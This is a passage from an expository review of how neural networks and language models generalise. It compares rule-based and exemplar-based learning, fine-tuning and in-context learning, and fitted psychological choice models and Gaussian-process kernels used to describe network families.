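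In the task with points on a plane, the researchers used a much smaller proportion of the held-out combination, only 1 or 10 per cent of its class. The accuracy gap still shrank sharply, while the correlation stayed at 0.58.

### Better accuracy from less varied data

Some naturally occurring datasets also resemble partial exposure. CelebA has many blond women but few blond men. Dasgupta and colleagues held out all the blond men for testing and trained a small ResNet on the other three groups to tell men from women. It classified 60.2 per cent of the blond men correctly. When they also removed the blond women from the training set, accuracy on blond men rose to 75.1 per cent.

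The same happened when the network judged hair colour instead. Discarding the men who were not blond raised accuracy on blond men from 49.8 to 68.2 per cent.

This result goes against the usual advice that more varied data helps. A rule learner would have kept its boundary when given the extra group, because that boundary already classified those photographs correctly. The ResNet changed its boundary to account for them, which made it less accurate on the missing combination.

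The protocol keeps the training sets the same size, so more photographs of the remaining groups replace the discarded ones. The gain is also only for blond men, and a network that has never seen a blond woman may well do worse on blond women. The result is therefore not a general case for discarding data. Adding photographs of blond men, where they exist, is the more obvious remedy.

### Weights and context

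All these networks learned by changing their weights. Chan and colleagues used partial exposure to compare this with learning in context. Each stimulus was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each of two features, so neither feature was easier. A small transformer received 12 labeled stimuli and then had to label a 13th.

To study learning in weights, they kept each stimulus's label fixed throughout training and made the 12 examples irrelevant, so the network had to store the labels. To study learning in context, they reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so only the examples in the prompt could supply them. In these sequences, the final stimulus always matched one of the kinds of stimulus in the prompt. Both strategies work equally well in that case, so the training favoured neither.

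When the labels were in the weights, the model followed the rule every time in all ten training runs, but its answers split evenly when the labels were in the prompt. The prompt also contained a third label with its own examples, so the even split is unlikely to be just guessing. The pattern held whether or not one combination was shown twice as often to balance the labels.

Chan and colleagues made a transformer rule-based in context by training it on partial-exposure sequences in which the rule's answer was always correct. The training and test sequences had the same layout, so this result shows that training can produce the bias, but not how far the bias would carry over to other problems.

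With pretrained language models, they used sentences about coloured shapes with nonsense names, such as "a red triangle is hib". They repeated each example six times in shuffled order, then gave the model a new combination to complete. Because the model might not treat colour and shape as equally important, they used a cue-conflict prompt as the baseline. Partial exposure makes either colour or shape the better predictor, and they measured how rule-based a model is by how much more often it follows that feature than in the baseline.

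Measuring the rise from the cue conflict, rather than the drop from zero shot as EvR does, has the advantage that the baseline already includes the feature preference. The film-review network's accuracy rose from 19.7 per cent in the cue conflict to 30.1 per cent in partial exposure, whereas a pure rule learner would have reached the network's zero-shot level of 84 per cent. The network covered 10 of the 64 points in between. By this measure it is still mostly exemplar-based, and this time its preference for the word "film" can't account for the whole result.

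By this measure, the model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based for both colour and shape, and one with 7 billion fell between it and the smallest model. In the baseline, the largest model preferred colour to shape, whereas Allen and colleagues later found that vision-language models preferred shape to colour on average.

Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language is full of rule-like structure, which only larger models pick up. Their results with small transformers fit this explanation, since suitable training data made the models more rule-based in context, while extra layers and attention heads did not. But Chan and colleagues did not retrain a language model on text with less of that structure, so the explanation remains a guess.

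### Do networks lean towards rules or exemplars?

Dasgupta and colleagues found that networks learning in their weights tend to generalize by similarity to examples, which is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' finding that transformers learning in their weights generalize entirely by rules.

The stimuli are not an obvious explanation for the difference, because Chan and colleagues designed theirs as a higher-dimensional version of the points on a plane, where ordinary networks had shown an intermediate EvR. The architectures differed, and the amount of training may have differed too; the transformers were trained for 200,000 steps. Training length is a plausible cause, because some transformers in the grammar experiments adopted the tree-structure rule only long after their accuracy had levelled off. An experiment that varied these factors one at a time could show which was responsible,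 but neither paper includes one.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, report almost the reverse of the pattern in Chan and colleagues. In one of their tasks, a network learns where coloured animals belong on a grid, with colour setting one coordinate and the kind of animal setting the other. The network is given nine examples, covering one full row and one full column, and has to place the remaining combinations. Networks that learned the examples in their weights failed to combine what they had learned. When the examples were given in context instead, networks first trained on many related tasks could place the new combinations, and so could existing language models.

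The in-context results conflict less than they seem to, because in both studies the networks learned the in-context strategy that their training rewarded. Russin and colleagues deliberately gave their networks practice on rule-like tasks, much as Chan and colleagues did when they reversed the in-context bias. The results for learning in weights do conflict, although the tasks are not equivalent. One let the network ignore a feature altogether, while the other required it to combine both features in a way it had not seen, from only nine examples.

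*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence about the weights of GPT-J, an older pretrained language model whose training text is public. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Some adjective endings regularly take one suffix, as in "availability" and "selfishness", while adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The researchers fitted a rule-based model and an exemplar model to the words in GPT-J's training text, then compared the two models' choices of suffix with GPT-J's on 200 invented adjectives.

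For the regular endings, the two cognitive models matched GPT-J equally well, so those words were no help in choosing between the models. For "-ous", the best exemplar model agreed with GPT-J on 70.3 per cent of choices and the best rule model on 65.7 per cent. For "-ive", the figures were 68.8 and 66.2 per cent, and that difference was not statistically significant.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not use rules here. The margins are thin for such a firm conclusion, and the exemplar model did better than the rule models only when it counted every occurrence of a word, and worse when it counted each word once. A better argument is that GPT-J was sensitive to how often individual words appeared in its training text, even for regular endings. A rule that applies to every adjective in "-able" does not explain that sensitivity. So learning in weights does not reliably produce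 rules, at least in an untidy part of English.

### Fine-tuning against prompting

Since 2025, several studies have compared the two kinds of learning in large language models by giving a model the same information either through fine-tuning, which changes the weights, or in the prompt. The studies below do not use the three-condition protocol, but they test how broadly models generalize from the information.

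One test in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) examined the "reversal curse", in which a model fine-tuned on statements in one direction often fails to answer in the other. The experiments mainly used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The training data gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, and the test asked the model to match the description to one of four names. The model was right almost every time when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning.

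Guessing would have given about 25 per cent, so the fine-tuned model was systematically preferring other names, which had appeared as answers during training. As with the film reviews, a score below chance points to a preference for something the network had learned to use, not just a failure to generalise.

The advantage of context was smaller in other tests. It was still noticeable when invented words replaced the celebrities. The researchers also built a web of facts about 110 categories, disguised with nonsense words. On this data, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. Context hardly helped when the data stated only one fact about a category.

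Lampinen and colleagues then gave a language model the training data in context, had it write out inferences from them, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model often outperformed the prompted one, so the weights can hold this information in a flexible form if the training data state it explicitly. The main experiments used only one model, which is now well behind the best ones, although other researchers had seen the reversal failure in several models.

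Some of the same researchers propose an explanation in *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025). The title comes from old experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered through a maze, ignoring the food and water. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. The researchers propose that networks mostly lack this ability to learn information that only becomes useful later when they learn by changing their weights. A network that learns "Plato taught Aristotle" while practising the question "Who did Plato teach?" stores what helps with that question, and may be unable to say who taught Aristotle. It can answer either question if the original sentence is in the prompt. In their experiments, a system that retrieved relevant past examples into its context overcame many of these failures. The retrieval was idealised,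 because the relevant examples were identified in advance, so the results show what good retrieval could achieve rather than what a working system would.

This helps to explain why learning in weights can look rule-based in one study and rigid in another. In the partial-exposure test, the network has to label a new object, and labelling is the task it was trained on, whereas a reversal requires it to use facts it has already learned in a new task. *Latent learning* predicts good generalisation in the partial-exposure test and poor generalisation in the reversal.

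Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that earlier comparisons conflicted because they were unfair. Some used different numbers of examples or models of different sizes for fine-tuning and in-context learning, and others stopped fine-tuning after a single pass through the data. They had 18 open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, learn artificial languages made of strings that follow a hidden grammar. They then tested whether each model gave a higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with a single error.

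Fine-tuning worked better than learning from the prompt when the test strings came from the language that the model had learned. With fine-tuning, all 18 models became nearly perfect, while their ability to learn from the prompt varied widely and depended on which symbols made up the strings. When the researchers changed the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and only on the language most similar to the original.

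They also compared inductive biases by checking whether the same strings were hard to predict for the fine-tuned and the prompted model. The correlation was positive but tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the biases start out similar and diverge as the model masters the language. But the early similarity may arise because both versions are still close to the same pretrained model after only a few examples. The same strings would then be hard for both, even if they were learning in quite different ways. We also can't tell from this measure whether either version was using rules or similarity.

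So "rules from weights, exemplars from context" describes certain small transformers and is not a general law. For large language models, the claim about weights remains largely untested with the original design, which would require retraining them. Researchers could instead fine-tune an open model on nonsense names for coloured shapes, which would take much less compute. They could give one copy the partial-exposure examples in fine-tuning and another copy the same examples in its prompt. Cue-conflict versions of each condition would measure feature preference, and zero-shot versions would measure basic competence.

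## Fitting psychological choice models to a network's answers

The exemplar-versus-rule score is the difference between two averages. In the film reviews, a preference for one word inflated the score. A fitted cognitive model can use separate parameters for the preference and the strategy.

### From a score to a fitted model

The researcher writes down several models that could have produced the network's answers and calculates the probability each assigns to those answers. Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters to make this probability as high as possible. The researcher then compares the fitted models on answers not used for fitting.

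Suppose ten networks from one family see the two ambiguous examples, and eight then name the green circle by its colour. In a coin-toss model, each network picks a name at random, so the ten answers have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. In the one-parameter colour-preference model from earlier, each network goes by colour with probability *w*, so the answers have a probability of *w*⁸(1 − *w*)², which peaks at about 0.0067 when *w* is 0.8.

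The colour-preference model was bound to do at least as well, because setting *w* to 0.5 turns it into the coin-toss model. Extra parameters always help on the answers used for fitting, but they can hurt on new ones, which is why held-out answers matter. When there are too few answers to set any aside, researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each parameter:

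$$\text{BIC} = k\ln N - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *N* is the number of answers and *L̂* is the highest probability the model can give them. A lower BIC is better. The coin-toss model scores 13.9 and the colour-preference model 12.3. If both were equally plausible beforehand, each model's posterior probability is roughly proportional to e^(−BIC/2), so the colour-preference model has a posterior probability of 0.68. If 80 networks out of 100 had chosen by colour, the same calculation would give more than 0.9999.

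A comparison like this ranks only the models included in it. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise researchers to include rival models that could plausibly be right and to put equal effort into fitting them. They add that, in their experience, modelling is rarely informative when simpler analyses show no effect, so it can't replace a well-designed cue conflict. Some researchers now automate the search for candidate models. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, describe GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes cognitive models as code. On human data, these models matched or beat the best handcrafted ones.

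Ma and Peters note that psychologists usually fit a model to each person separately. Fitting each network separately is also useful, because an average can hide differences between networks. If 84 of 100 networks always answer "dax" and the other 16 always answer "fep", the average rate of "dax" is 0.84, the same as if every network answered "dax" 84 per cent of the time. Unlike people, many networks output a probability for each label, so a researcher can fit a single network's probabilities directly.

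### The generalised context model

The generalised context model is a widely used exemplar model of how people categorise. It treats every stored example as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as colour and shape. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, gives the probability of putting object *i* in category *J* as its similarity to the stored members of *J*, divided by its similarity to everything stored:

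$$P(J \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} N_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{K}\sum_{k \in K} N_k\, s_{ik}}$$

*N*ⱼ is how often example *j* appeared in training, and *s*ᵢⱼ is its similarity to the test object. Similarity falls exponentially with distance:

$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}, \qquad d_{ij} = \sum_m w_m\,|x_{im} - x_{jm}|$$

The textbook chapter *Categorization* explains the two kinds of parameter in this version. The sensitivity, *c*, sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. The attention weights, *w*ₘ, which add up to 1, set how much each feature counts towards that distance.

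This example uses the partial-exposure training set, with the green diamond counted twice because it makes up half the set. The test object is the green circle, the sensitivity is 2, and two objects differ by 1 on each feature they don't share.

| Training item | Count | Similarity to green circle, equal attention | Similarity to green circle, 0.9 of attention on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond (dax) | 2 | e⁻¹ = 0.368 | e⁻⁰·² = 0.819 |
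| Purple circle (fep) | 1 | e⁻¹ = 0.368 | e⁻¹·⁸ = 0.165 |
| Purple diamond (fep) | 1 | e⁻² = 0.135 | e⁻² = 0.135 |

With equal attention, the probability of "dax" is 0.736 ÷ (0.736 + 0.368 + 0.135), or about 0.59. This is the nearly undecided exemplar learner from the partial-exposure test. With 0.9 of the attention on colour, the probability is 1.637 ÷ (1.637 + 0.165 + 0.135), or about 0.84.

An exemplar model that attends mostly to one feature behaves like a rule learner. It still stores every example and compares the green circle with all of them, but it treats the purple circle as almost as different from the green circle as the purple diamond is. Its exemplar-versus-rule score would therefore be close to zero, like a rule learner's.

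A noisy rule is a simpler model that gives the same answer. If the learner goes by colour but guesses 32 per cent of the time, it says "dax" with probability 0.68 + 0.16 = 0.84.

A prototype model stores only the average of each category. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths compare it with the exemplar model in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*. In both models, similarity falls exponentially with distance, but the prototype model measures only the distance to each category's average. Here the average dax is a green diamond, and the average fep is purple and halfway between a circle and a diamond. With the same sensitivity and attention weights as before, the probability of "dax" is 0.62 when attention is equal and 0.85 when colour has a weight of 0.9.

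### Test items that separate the models

Three quite different models therefore give the green circle probabilities within a percentage point of each other. Testing the training items as well hardly helps to tell the models apart, but testing objects of an intermediate colour does. The table gives each model's probability of "dax". The exemplar and prototype models place 0.9 of the attention on colour, and the rule's cut-off is halfway between purple and green.

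| Test object | Exemplar | Prototype | Noisy colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Green circle | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Purple diamond | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Circle three-quarters of the way from purple to green | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The exemplar model assigns the green diamond to its category with slightly higher probability than the green circle, while the rule gives both the same probability. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would require more than 3,000 answers for each object. Detecting the drop in probability from the green circle to the three-quarters-green circle would require about 110 answers for each.

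According to the course notes *Introduction to Categorization Models*, rule models predict sharp category boundaries and less sensitivity to similarity once the learner has its rule. But a gradual boundary is not conclusive evidence against a rule, because a learner with a strict rule will also show a gradual boundary if it misjudges colours near the cut-off.

In a harder test, the network trains on several shades of green, all daxes except for one olive circle that is a fep, and then classifies shades on either side of olive. The exemplar model predicts extra "fep" answers for these neighbouring shades too, if its sensitivity is high enough. A single cut-off on colour can't produce that pattern, however noisy it is. A learner with a rule and one memorised exception should get olive right without treating the neighbouring shades differently.

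Repeating one training example changes an exemplar model's answers to similar objects, so the counts, *N*ⱼ, provide a further test. Hofmann and colleagues used a frequency effect of this sort to argue that GPT-J was not using rules.

None of this distinguishes exemplar models from prototype models. That requires categories whose averages are a poor guide to membership. Suppose small and large circles are feps and medium ones are daxes. The average fep is a medium circle, identical to the average dax, so a prototype model chooses between the two labels at random. An exemplar model with a sensitivity of 2 classifies a medium circle as a dax 73 per cent of the time.

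Natural categories may not offer such clean cases. Battleday and colleagues describe a study that fitted prototype and exemplar models to more than 500,000 human judgements of small photographs, using image networks and older computer-vision methods to supply each photograph's position in the feature space. The two kinds of model did about equally well, and the choice of method for supplying the positions mattered much more. In simulations, exemplar models did better when there were few dimensions, but the advantage disappeared with many dimensions and a very large number of training examples. Although these results are about people, anyone who fits these models to an image classifier also has to choose a feature space first, and a poor choice could easily outweigh the difference between the models.

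### Parameter recovery

Before interpreting a fitted parameter, a researcher should check that the fitting procedure could have found the right value. In parameter recovery, the researcher does this by choosing parameter values, simulating answers from the model, fitting the model to those answers and comparing the fitted values with the chosen ones. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, for example, simulated 200 people with widely varying parameters and found high correlations between the true and fitted values.

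The green circle shows how recovery can fail. Attention of 0.9 on colour with a sensitivity of 2 gives "dax" a probability of 0.84, but so does attention of 0.7 with a sensitivity of 3.3. A researcher couldn't tell which pair produced the answers about the green circle, however many there were. For the green diamond, the first pair gives "dax" a probability of 0.87 and the second gives 0.94, so adding that item to the test makes the parameters recoverable. A simulation would have revealed the problem before anyone trained a network.

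How well a model's parameters can be recovered also depends on the number of answers. The simulations in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* recovered all six of a model's parameters with correlations above 0.97 from 25,000 trials per person. With 200 trials, one parameter's correlation fell to 0.85 while the others stayed above 0.98. A single recovery figure for the whole model can therefore hide poor recovery of the parameter a study is about.

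Researchers can check model selection in the same way, by simulating data from each model and seeing whether the comparison selects the model that generated them. In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, BIC selected the correct model in 104 of 120 simulations from one model and 101 of 120 from the other. The authors consider this good recovery, though BIC selected the wrong model about one time in seven.

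### Learning from good and bad outcomes

The models so far describe a learner after training has finished. Others describe how a learner's choices change after each outcome. Psychologists often study these changes with bandit tasks, in which the player has to discover the odds of slot machines.

The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic account of learning in people and animals, keeps an estimated value *V* for each machine. After a payout *r*, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the payout:

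$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the gap that one outcome closes. A common extension uses one rate, α⁺, when the outcome is better than expected and another, α⁻, when it is worse. The model then turns values into choices with the softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing machine *a* is:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta V(k)}}$$

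When β is zero the choices are random, and as β grows the model picks the higher value more and more reliably.

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) fitted these models to Claude v1.3, a 2023 language model, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. In their first task, Claude visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each. Each casino had two machines, each with a 25 or 75 per cent chance of paying 50 cents and otherwise paying nothing. After every choice, the researchers added the outcome to a list in the prompt and asked for the next choice, so all the learning took place in context. They ran the task 50 times and fitted the models to each run separately.

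Claude learned over repeated visits, with the reward it missed by not choosing the better machine falling from about 9 cents on the first visit to 5 cents on the last. The fitted learning rates were 0.87 for good outcomes and 0.10 for bad ones, and the two-rate model had an average posterior probability of 0.93 when compared with the one-rate model. People show a similar but milder asymmetry in the same task.

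With these rates, the model learns much more from a win than from a loss. If a machine's value starts at 25 cents, the average payout, one win raises it to about 47 cents, and a loss straight afterwards lowers it only to 42. Six losses in a row would be needed to undo the win. If another machine is still valued at 25 cents and β is 10 (per dollar), the model chooses the first machine again about 85 per cent of the time after one win and one loss. With a rate of 0.5 for both wins and losses, it would choose that machine only 35 per cent of the time.

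In the second task, Claude also saw what the other machine would have paid. The asymmetry reversed for the machine it had rejected, with bad outcomes counting for more than good ones. A simpler model with one rate for outcomes that confirmed the choice and another for outcomes that contradicted it beat the four-rate model, with a posterior probability of 0.92. In the third task, the prompt attributed some of the choices to "someone else". The best model had unequal rates for Claude's own choices and a single rate for the other player's, but the evidence for it was weaker, with a posterior probability of 0.77.

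### What the learning rates might be hiding

A posterior probability of 0.93 favors the model with two learning rates over the model with one, but it doesn't measure how many of Claude's choices the better model predicts correctly. With human data, some prediction error is unavoidable because people are inconsistent, and researchers can estimate how much by training a flexible neural network to predict the choices. Oh and Gobet recommend their own networks for this purpose. The standard should be much stricter for Claude, because Schubert and colleagues set its temperature to zero, which makes a language model give its most probable answer every time. A complete description would then predict nearly every choice, and the softmax rule treats as random whatever the cognitive model has missed.

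One candidate explanation is a habit of repeating choices. Of the five models that Wilson and Collins recommend considering for bandit tasks, two include a "choice kernel", which tracks how often the player has recently chosen each machine and favours the frequent ones. A player with this habit often stays with a machine after a loss. A model without the habit can fit the same behaviour with a low learning rate for bad outcomes. Neither of the two models in the first task included such a habit. It might also explain the other results, since Claude isn't repeating its own choices when someone else does the choosing.

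Schubert and colleagues accept that another process could produce the pattern, but say that experiments on people have not yet supported the alternatives. Language models allow a more direct check than people do, because the researcher writes the prompt. Two prompts could list identical choices and differ only in one payout, so any difference between the answers would have to come from that payout. Comparing good and bad payouts at several points in the list would measure the asymmetry without fitting a learning rate.

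Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to earn as much as possible in these tasks. The transformers outperformed both Claude and people, and the fitted models showed the same three patterns. The researchers take this as evidence that the asymmetry is rational in these tasks, but leave open whether it persists in tasks where it would hurt performance.

The researchers trained the transformers this way because it produces nearly optimal Bayesian learners, and such a learner's beliefs about a slot machine are not optimistic. If every win probability is equally likely at the start, its estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after a win and returns to 1/2 if a loss follows. So if the transformers were close to optimal, at least some of the fitted asymmetry must come from how they chose between machines rather than how they updated their beliefs. The same could be true of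 Claude, in which case "optimism bias" would be a misleading name for the asymmetry.

### The same parameters across many language models

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran seven psychology experiments, including the four-casino task, on 35 language models and extracted ten measures of behaviour. Of the seven well-known models presented in detail, all but Google's text-bison showed a very strong optimism bias. The two studies share researchers and use the same task, so *CogBench* extends the finding to more language models but not to a new situation. The question about repeated choices applies to it too.

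CogBench shows that behavioural measures can reveal differences that scores miss. In one task, the player pumps up an imaginary balloon for a growing reward and loses that reward if the balloon bursts. Two versions of LLaMA-2-70, one fine-tuned for chat, earned the same score, but their risk-taking was at opposite extremes. In a bandit task designed to measure exploration, most of the well-known models earned more than people while exploring less.

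All these systems date from 2023 or earlier, so the fitted values are best treated as history.

### Does a fitted parameter predict a different task?

If a learning rate describes something stable about a language model, it should help to predict what that model does in other tasks. Psychologists have made such predictions about people in some cases. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky had people learn to identify 16 objects individually and used their mistakes to map how similar the objects seemed. Together with the exemplar model, this map accurately predicted how people sorted the same objects into categories in four other tasks, but only when the attention weights could change from task to task. Similarly, a network that puts 0.9 of its attention on colour in one task may not do so in the next.

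For language models, the closest thing to such a test is a comparison between the tasks Schubert and colleagues used. Claude's learning rate for good outcomes was 0.87 in the first task and 0.35 for its own choices in the third, while its rate for bad outcomes barely changed, from 0.10 to 0.08. Claude learned more from good outcomes than bad ones in both tasks, but the difference was much smaller in the third. The tasks also differed in their payouts and number of casinos, but both were slot-machine games with similar wording, so a parameter that changes this much between them is unlikely to predict behaviour in, say, a shopping task.

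Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that these experiments predict how language models behave outside the laboratory. Researchers have shown this for people, whose risk-taking in the balloon task, for instance, correlates with the risky behaviour they report in everyday life. A language model's training data may also include descriptions of the original experiments, which would make its answers in those experiments a poor guide to its answers elsewhere.

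Their results on prompting are another reason for caution. In one of their tasks, each choice leads to one of two places that may contain treasure, and the task measures how much a player uses knowledge of what leads where to plan ahead. On average across five language models, asking the model to reason step by step raised this measure by 65 per cent, and asking it to first "take a step back" and consider the general principles raised it by 119 per cent. A researcher who changes the prompt should therefore fit the parameter again.

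A choice model that predicts a network's held-out answers from the same experiments may still predict its answers poorly in new ones. Oh and Gobet show this for the reverse case, in which language models predict people's choices. They fine-tuned 14 language models on choices from 160 psychology experiments and tested them on new participants in experiments of the same kind. All 14 predicted these choices better than the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did so on 18 new experiments.

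## Describing a family of networks as a prior over functions

The choice models in the previous section predict which of a few labels a network will pick. Many networks instead output a number, such as a price or a position, which can take infinitely many values. Such a network computes a function, which assigns an output to every possible input. When many networks from one family learn the same examples, the family's inductive bias determines which functions they learn most often.

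One way to describe this bias is to fit a Gaussian process to the networks' outputs. Another, which works only for very small problems, is to generate networks at random and count how often they compute each function.

### What a kernel says about a function

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several quantities. Researchers usually set the average output to zero everywhere, so the main choice left is the kernel, a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs should agree. Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that this choice determines almost everything about how a Gaussian process generalises.

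A common choice is the Matérn 5/2 kernel. For two inputs a distance *r* apart, Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give it as:

$$k(r) = \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{5}\,r}{\ell} + \frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{5}\,r}{\ell}\right)$$

The lengthscale, ℓ, sets how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs become unrelated. Suppose the inputs are circles whose colours run from purple, at 0, to green, at 1. The output is a score, positive for a dax and negative for a fep. The only training example is a green circle with a score of 1, and the Gaussian process has to predict the score of a purple circle.

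| Lengthscale for colour | Predicted score of the purple circle | Standard deviation of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

With a short lengthscale for colour, the green circle's score barely helps predict the purple circle's, while a long lengthscale gives both circles nearly the same score. When the inputs have several features, each can have its own lengthscale. These lengthscales work much like the attention weights in the generalised context model, except that a *long* lengthscale means the feature has little influence.

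With more training examples, the predicted output at a new input is a weighted sum of the training outputs:

$$\bar{f}(x_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}$$

Here **y** is the vector of training outputs, **k**₍*₎ contains the kernel values between the new input and each training input, *K* contains the kernel values between the training inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. The inverted matrix reduces the influence of duplicate examples. A second copy of the green diamond changes almost nothing in a Gaussian process with very little noise, whereas it doubled the diamond's influence in the generalised context model.

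Researchers usually choose the lengthscale by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the functions the Gaussian process allows. For *n* outputs, its logarithm is:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K+\sigma^2 I| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term is higher when the outputs follow the pattern that the kernel predicts. The second term penalises a kernel that allows many patterns, because such a kernel spreads its probability over all of them.

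Suppose a trained network scores the green circle 1 and the purple circle −1. If we ignore noise, a lengthscale of 0.5 makes this pair of scores about 60 times as probable as a lengthscale of 2 does. If the network scores both circles 1, a lengthscale of 2 makes the scores about 2.5 times as probable as a lengthscale of 0.5 does. The fitted lengthscale can therefore show whether a network uses colour.

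### Fitting one kernel to many networks

Li and colleagues turn this into a procedure for describing a whole network family:

1. Pick a network from the family and a dataset from a collection of related datasets, both at random.
2. Train the network on part of the dataset, then record its predictions for the inputs in the other part.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the one set of kernel parameters that maximises the product of the marginal likelihoods of all the recorded predictions.

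The researcher then reads the fitted kernel, for example by looking at how quickly it falls with distance.

The fit uses only the networks' predictions, not the correct outputs. If the true function has ten waves and every network predicts a nearly flat line, the fitted lengthscale should be long. Fitting the kernel to the correct outputs would give a short lengthscale, which would describe the data rather than the networks.

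Gaussian processes suit this job partly because, as Neal proved in 1996, a network with one hidden layer and random weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer gets wider. Roughly, this is because the output is a sum of many small independent contributions, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. Later researchers extended the result to deep networks and derived the kernels mathematically. Li and colleagues instead learn the kernel from networks of ordinary size, so they needn't assume infinite width.

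The fitted kernel describes a prior only if the networks are untrained. For trained networks, Li and colleagues say that it captures an implicit posterior, which also depends on the training data. A family with no particular bias toward smooth functions would still get a long lengthscale if it were trained on plenty of smooth data. Comparing families trained on the same datasets is therefore safer than interpreting one family's kernel alone.

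As a first check, the researchers fitted kernels to untrained networks that used either sine or ReLU as their activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its input. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Functions drawn from the fitted Gaussian processes reproduced the waves of the sine networks, and varied faster when the networks had 32 layers than when they had 16. They only partly reproduced the ReLU networks, because the kernel could not produce the sharp corner around which those networks' outputs rose and fell.

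### What the fitted kernels showed

Two of the main demonstrations test the method by reproducing known results. The first concerns spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. Rahaman and colleagues had shown this for deep ReLU networks in 2019 by breaking their outputs down into frequencies.

Li and colleagues trained 20 such networks on sums of ten sine waves. At several points during training, they fitted a spectral mixture kernel, which represents a function's variation as a mixture of frequencies. Early in training the fitted kernel contained only low frequencies, and the range widened as training went on. So a network whose training is stopped early will tend to learn a function that is too smooth for the data.

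The second demonstration used untrained networks with 16 to 512 layers. In very deep networks, the fitted kernel dropped sharply towards zero with distance, because the function varied so fast that even nearby inputs had unrelated outputs. This happened at 256 layers for ReLU networks and at 512 for sine networks. Before training, such a network has a prior under which knowing the output for one input gives almost no information about the output for any other.

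The other two demonstrations try to save work or make predictions. To find out how much one training example influences a network, the direct method is to remove the example, retrain the network and see what changes. A Gaussian process can do this for every example after inverting its matrix *K* once. If the model leaves out example *i*, its prediction for that example is:

$$\mu_i = y_i - \frac{[K^{-1}\mathbf{y}]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

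Li and colleagues tested this on ten networks that had learned a curve with fast wiggles on the left and slow ones on the right. For some of the most influential points, leaving the point out of the Gaussian process gave predictions that agreed with those of networks retrained without it. Across all points, the two measures of influence were positively correlated. The worst mismatches were always at the leftmost points, where Gaussian processes are known to overestimate influence. A researcher could use the method to shortlist examples and then retrain without each of them.

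The last demonstration predicts the generalisation gap, a network's error on test data minus its error on training data. The researchers fitted one Matérn kernel to the correct outputs in the training set and another to the networks' predictions on separate validation inputs. Each kernel had one lengthscale per feature. If the two sets of lengthscales are similar, the networks rely on roughly the features that matter in the data, so they should generalise well.

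This held for small networks trained on a range of standard regression datasets. The gap was smaller when the lengthscales matched more closely, with Pearson correlations between −0.53 and −0.86 depending on the activation function and length of training. The correlations remained moderate to high after removing any single dataset.

Each of those correlations compares one kind of network across different datasets, so it mainly shows which datasets will give that network trouble. An engineer more often has one dataset and wants to choose a network. Li and colleagues also tested this case, using 32 combinations of activation function, depth, width and learning rate. The relationship went in the expected direction in five of seven datasets. That is weak support on its own, because if both directions were equally likely, a result of at least five out of seven would occur about 23 per cent of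 the time. The researchers had also left out datasets on which the match in lengthscales hardly varied between networks.

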